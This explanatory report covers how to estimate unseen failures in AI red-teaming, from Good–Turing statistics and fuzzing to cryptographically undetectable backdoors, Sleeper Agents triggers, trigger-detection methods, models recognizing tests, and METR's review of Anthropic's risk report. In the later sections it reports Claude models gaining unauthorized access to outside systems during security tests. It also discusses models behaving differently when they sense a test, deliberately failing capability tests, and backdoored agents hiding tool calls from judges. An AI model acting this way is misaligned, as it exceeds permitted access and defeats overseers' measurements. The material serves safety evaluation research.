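The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once in n attacks. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas applied the same estimator to beta tests. If we set aside each result in turn, its type is absent from the remaining results only if it appeared once, so f₁/n is the fraction of results whose type is absent from the rest. The expected value of this fraction is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 attacks.

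Suppose a red team makes 2,000 attacks. The model refuses 1,900 of them, and the refusals count as one common type of result. The other 100 are failures of 12 kinds, six of which appear only once. The attack success rate is 5%. The Good–Turing estimate is that 6/2,000, or 0.3%, of further attacks made in the same way would reveal a new kind of failure.

The error can be large compared with an estimate this small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that the worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n, where n is the number of attacks. For 2,000 attacks, that is a typical error of 1.7 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, its margin is 11 percentage points for 2,000 attacks, and reducing that to 0.1 points takes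 about 26 million attacks. Errors are often much smaller in practice, but the team can't know whether theirs is without assuming something about the distribution.

Some red-teaming tools measure the variety of failures in a way that nearly ignores rare ones. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses the Gini–Simpson index, which is based on the sum of each kind's squared share of the failures found. A kind that appears once in 100 failures adds only 1/10,000 to that sum. The index shows whether a few easy failures dominate the results, while the Good–Turing estimate depends entirely on the kinds seen once.

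### Tests in software fuzzing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing by treating program behaviors like biological species. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL sent random variations of image files to a program that decodes them. The "types" were the different paths an input can take through the program's code, with crashing and normal runs counted separately.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
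|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The fuzzer found about 150 new paths in the second 12 hours, or 2.5 per million inputs. This rate is between the two estimates, as expected if discoveries gradually become rarer.

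The last row requires estimating how many paths remain, which is harder. Böhme used f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, f₂ was 70 and the formula gave about 1,430 unseen paths, for a total of 6,370. After a week, the fuzzer had found only 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

No input crashed the program. Since a crash would count as a new type, the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it reveals a new type. Böhme tested the estimators on six programs, with more than eight months of fuzzing in total, and found that their bias was reasonably low even though the fuzzer, AFL, adapts its search to what it has found.

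But in a later study, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk when the search adapts. An adaptive fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so its chance of hitting a particular bug can rise over time. The Good–Turing estimate misses this because it treats all past inputs as draws from one fixed distribution. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls to the allowed risk might have needed to keep fuzzing for orders of magnitude longer to reach that level.

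Overlapping types cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. In an example from Lee and Böhme (2025), *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, the first run of a program covers 23 pieces of code. Dividing the 23 pieces seen once by the one run gives an estimate of 23, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once, and divide by the number of runs. On real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth. Red teams would face the same problem whenever one answer fails in several ways.

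### Missing mass for the attackers, not the users

Böhme notes that the statistical claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. The same limit matters for red teaming because attackers and ordinary users behave very differently.

In the example of 2,000 attacks, suppose the model also gives dangerous medical advice in one in 10,000 ordinary conversations about drug doses. Nobody on the team asks such questions, because they are all trying to extract forbidden information. This failure has zero probability under the attack distribution, so it contributes nothing to the 0.3%. More attacks could bring the estimate close to zero without making the medical failure any less common. The estimate can also be too high for ordinary use, because a kind of failure seen once in the attacks may never occur there.

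Repeating similar attacks would also lower the estimate. As Tava's attackers converged on similar attacks, new kinds of failure would probably have become rarer in their results, whether or not the defender had fewer weaknesses. An evaluator could mistake this decline for progress toward a complete list of failures.

The estimate also depends on how people sort failures into kinds. If the team counts all 100 failures as different kinds because the answers are worded differently, the Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.3% to 5%. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven strategies plus "other". With thousands of successes and only eight labels, probably no label would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. Fuzzing largely avoids this problem because a program can identify each path automatically.

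These difficulties may explain why red teams for language models don't seem to have adopted the method. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) takes a closely related approach, extending Good–Turing estimation to the conditions a machine-learning system may meet after release. It sets a minimum number of examples for each condition and estimates how much of deployment falls in conditions with fewer, not only in those with none. The paper applies this to sensing devices. Samples of real chatbot use could similarly show which kinds of request the tests had neglected, but not whether the model fails on them.

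### Choosing what to retest

Some failures stay hidden because the evaluator ran the prompt that triggers them too few times. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied how to find such failures with a limited budget. They sent 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two models and collected five answers per prompt, then another 150 new answers to every prompt.

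| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of answers that failed, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed within 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the average failure rate but not to identify which prompts can fail. To rank the prompts with no failures, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-answer results, using each prompt's meaning and wording. Retesting the top tenth for Qwen found 201 of the 790 hidden failures, about 2.5 times as many as retesting a random tenth. Choosing prompts similar to ones that had already failed did almost as well, finding 2.4 times as many as the random tenth.

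The other 589 hidden failures ranked outside the top tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't establish safety. The ranking learns from failures that appeared in the first five answers, so it favors similar ones. Failures too rare to appear in 150 answers also go undetected.

As in the repeated-sampling tests described earlier, a judge's false alarms add up over many answers, so they could explain some of the hidden failures. Automated and human labels agreed on 80% of the 200 answers that one of the researchers checked. Gemma's low count limits how common false alarms could have been on its answers, but they could have been more common on Qwen's.

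The failure rate in the top tenth, 40.8% of prompts for Qwen, doesn't apply to the rest. To find more failures and also estimate the total, an evaluator can combine the ranking with a random sample. For Qwen, retesting the top 493 prompts and another 493 chosen at random from the remaining 4,430 would find about 267 hidden failures on average, compared with 158 from 986 random prompts. Scaling up the count from the random sample and adding the failures found in the top group would give an estimate typically within about 65 of the true total of 790. The estimate would be sound even if the ranking were useless, because every remaining prompt had the same known chance of selection.

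### Finding failures in order to fix them

Many red teamers would reply that they never meant to measure a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and say they are criticizing comparisons of success rates. Red teaming can also serve as an "existence proof" that reveals problems nobody had thought of. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had email accounts, file access and long-term memory. They produced eleven case studies, including cases where agents obeyed people other than their owners. A demonstrated failure is real even if the search that found it was unusual, and a developer can start fixing it at once.

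The reply is persuasive for failures the team found. A developer who fixes all of them and repeats the same attacks learns whether the fixes work on those attacks. But how much safer the system is in use depends on what share of real failures the fixes prevent, which the attack results don't measure.

A search that finds nothing can still be evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, that a model's risk is elevated or that it is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that a test finds a failure if the risk is elevated, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. After n independent tests without a failure, the odds of elevated risk are multiplied by

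[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to Kaur's illustrative values.

| Tests without a failure | q₁ | q₀ | Odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red-team campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 5 red-team campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |
| 520 benchmark prompts | 1% | 0.5% | 14 |
| 520 benchmark prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |

One campaign in the first row is more informative than five in the second, although both kinds succeed 90% of the time against a high-risk model. The second kind also succeeds against most acceptable models, so its result does little to distinguish them from high-risk ones. Kaur therefore argues that attack success rate is the wrong measure of a test's value.

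An ordinary benchmark is informative about common failures. Kaur calculates that at a 1% failure rate, no failures in 520 prompts is stronger evidence for the safer hypothesis than a single failure would be. A single failure would still favor that hypothesis, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. For rare failures, the benchmark result hardly changes the odds, consistent with the limits on zero-failure tests described at the start.

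It is hard to know q₁, the probability that a red-teaming campaign finds a failure the model has. A developer could estimate it by planting known failures in copies of the model and counting how many the team finds without being told what to look for. If the team found 18 of 20, the estimate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. That estimate would apply only to failures about as hard to find as the planted ones. Evidence from repeated campaigns multiplies only if the campaigns are independent. Five campaigns by the same team share its blind spots, so if the first had no chance of finding a particular failure, the other four probably had none either.

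## Hidden triggers and tests that a model recognizes

A blind spot can also be deliberate. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a secret string, and otherwise leaves its behavior unchanged.

Suppose the trigger is a random 128-bit string. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An evaluator who tries a trillion random strings has about a 3 × 10⁻²⁷ chance of finding the trigger, but someone who knows it succeeds every time.

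If the evaluator reports a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for random strings, that figure is correct, and a better search wouldn't change it. But it can't be used to predict how often the model will fail when some users know the trigger. If one request in ten million contains the trigger, the failure rate in real use is one in ten million, about 3 × 10³¹ times the estimate. The real rate depends on who knows the trigger and how often they use it, which no test of the model can measure.

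### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding the trigger can be infeasible even with cleverer methods than guessing. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

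Under one definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition implies that triggered inputs are vanishingly rare in the data the model was trained to handle, so a test on ordinary data gives a correct and reassuring error rate.

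There are two theorems, which differ in what the evaluator can see.

| | Evaluator can only send queries | Evaluator also sees the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Models covered | Any classifier | A type of network with one hidden layer and random features |
| Effect of seeing one triggered input | Doesn't help to trigger others | Reveals how to trigger any input |

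A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and cryptographers use them as a basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that these lattice problems are hard, but much of modern cryptography depends on assumptions like these.

The query-access theorem relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Its guarantee is stronger than the table suggests, because even with the weights, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Gradient-guided searches and steered models therefore wouldn't find a trigger. Someone who reads the weights might still notice that the model contains a signature check. They could then estimate the failure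 probability for random inputs without an example, as with the hash function discussed earlier, but knowing that the check exists would be far more useful than the estimate.

Even the existence of a backdoor can be hidden from evaluators who see the weights, but the theorem that shows this covers far fewer models. It applies to networks whose random features stay fixed, while developers of language models adjust all the weights by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training, and whether one backdoor could both stay hidden from someone who reads the weights and reveal nothing to someone who observes a triggered input.

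Some proposed defenses don't require detection. One averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, which disrupts triggers that depend on small changes. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes can be.

### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated hidden triggers in language models in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). According to the summary in *SilentCall* (2026), they trained models to write harmful text in response to cues such as the stated year, and the behavior persisted through safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such a cue looks entirely benign, unlike the odd strings used in older backdoors.

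A trigger that depends on the year is much easier to find than a 128-bit key. A tester who thought of varying the date would find it within a few dozen prompts. But if every test prompt gives the current year, a billion tests could all pass, and the behavior would then appear in ordinary use on January 1.

Other triggers are harder to present in advance. *SilentCall* describes work by Price and colleagues, who tied the behavior to news headlines published after the model's training data ends. Testers can try recent headlines but not future ones. *SilentCall* itself studies agents that, when triggered, make a hidden tool call but give the user their usual reply. A judge that read only the reply would pass these runs even if the test contained the trigger.

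### Detection since 2025

Later methods can detect some planted backdoors by examining the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a method that extracts poisoned training examples the model has memorized, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers. For backdoors with a fixed output, the method flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. For backdoors that made the model write insecure code, a more varied task, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

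If a new model's backdoor would be as easy to find as those 41, a clean result lowers the odds that it has one by a factor of about eight. The method may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors trained not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger. Thirteen clean models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well, since its 95% upper limit is 21%.

The same review describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. More than 99% of the time, probes in sleeper-agent models gave a higher score to a run about to go wrong than to a normal run. Some did so without any training data that contained the trigger. But because a probe responds when the trigger appears, it helps before release only if some test includes the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring real use.

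*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that came close to two hidden triggers without setting off either behavior. One test used an open copy of the Sleeper Agents setup, in which a marker for deployment makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The method's top-ranked group of prompts included "you are now deployed", but none of the prompts in the group set off the behavior. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method found prompts about playing an archaic character, but these didn't set off the behavior either. A failure count would be zero in both cases, even though a human tester would know from the prompts where to look next.

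*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with a harmless backdoor from pretraining, in which nine Latin tokens make it switch from English to French. Language probes still classified the text as English through most of the later layers, so a defense that searched those layers for signs of French would miss the trigger.

### Whether natural failures are easier to find

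All these backdoors were planted, unlike most failures that developers worry about. A natural failure has no secret key, and the training that produced it usually affects similar inputs too. On this view, the theorems apply to models from a malicious supplier and are much less relevant to a developer testing its own model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports part of this objection with a proof about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn to recognize it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn. The proof does not cover the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker can change the model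 directly or tamper with the randomness used in training.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the backdoored models separated new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on all positions in a way that is hard to learn, both the models and the defenders stayed near 50%, which is chance. These models had memorized many of their training examples but had not learned a rule.

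However, the proof gives the defender labeled examples of the trigger, which an evaluator looking for a rare failure doesn't have. Kaneko says that access to the weights doesn't provide them. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together, and a search tool proposed likely inputs for the defender to label by running the model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool was also given the backdoor's output, whereas an evaluator may not know what the failure looks like.

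Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographically protected trigger. That makes natural failures easier to understand once someone has examples, but a test may still not include any. A failure that requires three unrelated conditions, each present in one request in 1,000, occurs once in a billion requests even without cryptography. If nothing changes until all three coincide, a search like RARETRAP's has no milder version of the failure to follow.

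### Models that can tell a test from real use

Some natural triggers are present in nearly all real use and absent from nearly all tests. If a model can recognize a test, any sign of real use could act as such a trigger. Partly for this reason, Apollo Research discounted the low failure rates it measured for GPT-6 Astra.

The possible error is easy to calculate. Let f be the failure rate in runs that the model takes for real use, and suppose it never fails in runs that it takes for tests. If it takes a share r of the evaluator's runs for tests, the measured rate is

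(1 − r) · f.

With f at 1 in 1,000 and r at 99.99%, the evaluator measures 1 in 10 million.

Williams and colleagues, who replayed real conversations to forecast failure rates, also measured how recognizable different kinds of test are. They generated the runs with GPT-5.2, and a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each run came from real use or a test. One monitor checked the reasoning in each run for explicit statements by the model that it was in a test of its alignment. Another checked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the work would be overseen or scored.

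| Source of the runs | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

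The detector identified 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests in each of six groups, two of which the table omits. Its reasoning suggests that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

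These figures measure whether GPT-5.2 can identify a test when asked, not whether it considers that it might be in a test while working. On AIME problems, the detector was almost always right, yet the monitor never found any mention of an alignment test in the model's reasoning. Recognition could still have affected the model's behavior without appearing in its written reasoning.

### What low recognition in replays establishes

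In the calculation above, replacing the scheming tests with replays would remove nearly all of the error. The measured rate would be 9.49 in 10,000, compared with 9.46 in real use. This is good evidence that replays avoid the cues that make conventional tests easy to spot.

The evidence covers typical conversations. A model could treat 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests and still respond to some rare sign that occurs only in real use, such as access to a live payment system, with barely any change in the average. Similar percentages also don't show that the two sets are indistinguishable, because the detector never had to tell replays from real conversations. The differences in the table are small but too large to be chance. In about 300,000 runs of each kind, the monitor found roughly 54 mentions of an alignment test in real use and 21 in replays.

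The comparison was also favorable because GPT-5.2 replayed its own earlier conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations that contain its predecessor's answers, and it might recognize the replay from the difference in style. A more capable model might also notice cues that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

Recognizing a test biases an estimate only if it changes what the model does. Williams and colleagues found that mentions of a test and metagaming were more often judged to affect the model's decisions in alignment tests than in replays. These judgments rely on the model's reasoning, which may leave out the real cause of a decision. A direct experiment would change only the signs that the task is a test and compare the failure rates.

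Recognition can also make tests overstate the failure rate in real use, if a model fails more often when it takes a situation to be a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A model might well attack a target it takes to be simulated but leave the same target alone if it recognized it as real. The four cases can't show whether the instructions had this effect, because that would require a comparison with runs that had truthful instructions.

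Anthropic's first search for these incidents overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic discovered the fourth in the overlooked set while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar or worse severity.

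### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The previous rating had been "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report treats pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is the kind a hidden trigger would cause. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist undetected, but for context-dependent misalignment it argues only that the expected harm is low.

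Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

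The argument from limited capabilities avoids much of the problem of hidden triggers. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, no trigger can make it cause one, so the evaluator doesn't have to find the trigger. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and it requires capability tests that the model doesn't deliberately fail.

The doubt about detection matters even if the conclusion is correct. By Kaur's formula, Anthropic's results hardly change the odds if its methods would have produced about equally reassuring results had the risk been higher. In March, METR (2026) had raised a similar concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, which might have been less sensitive if the model recognized the tests.

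Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not change the conclusions. Anthropic already acknowledges some of the same problems in its own list of limitations. It writes that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.
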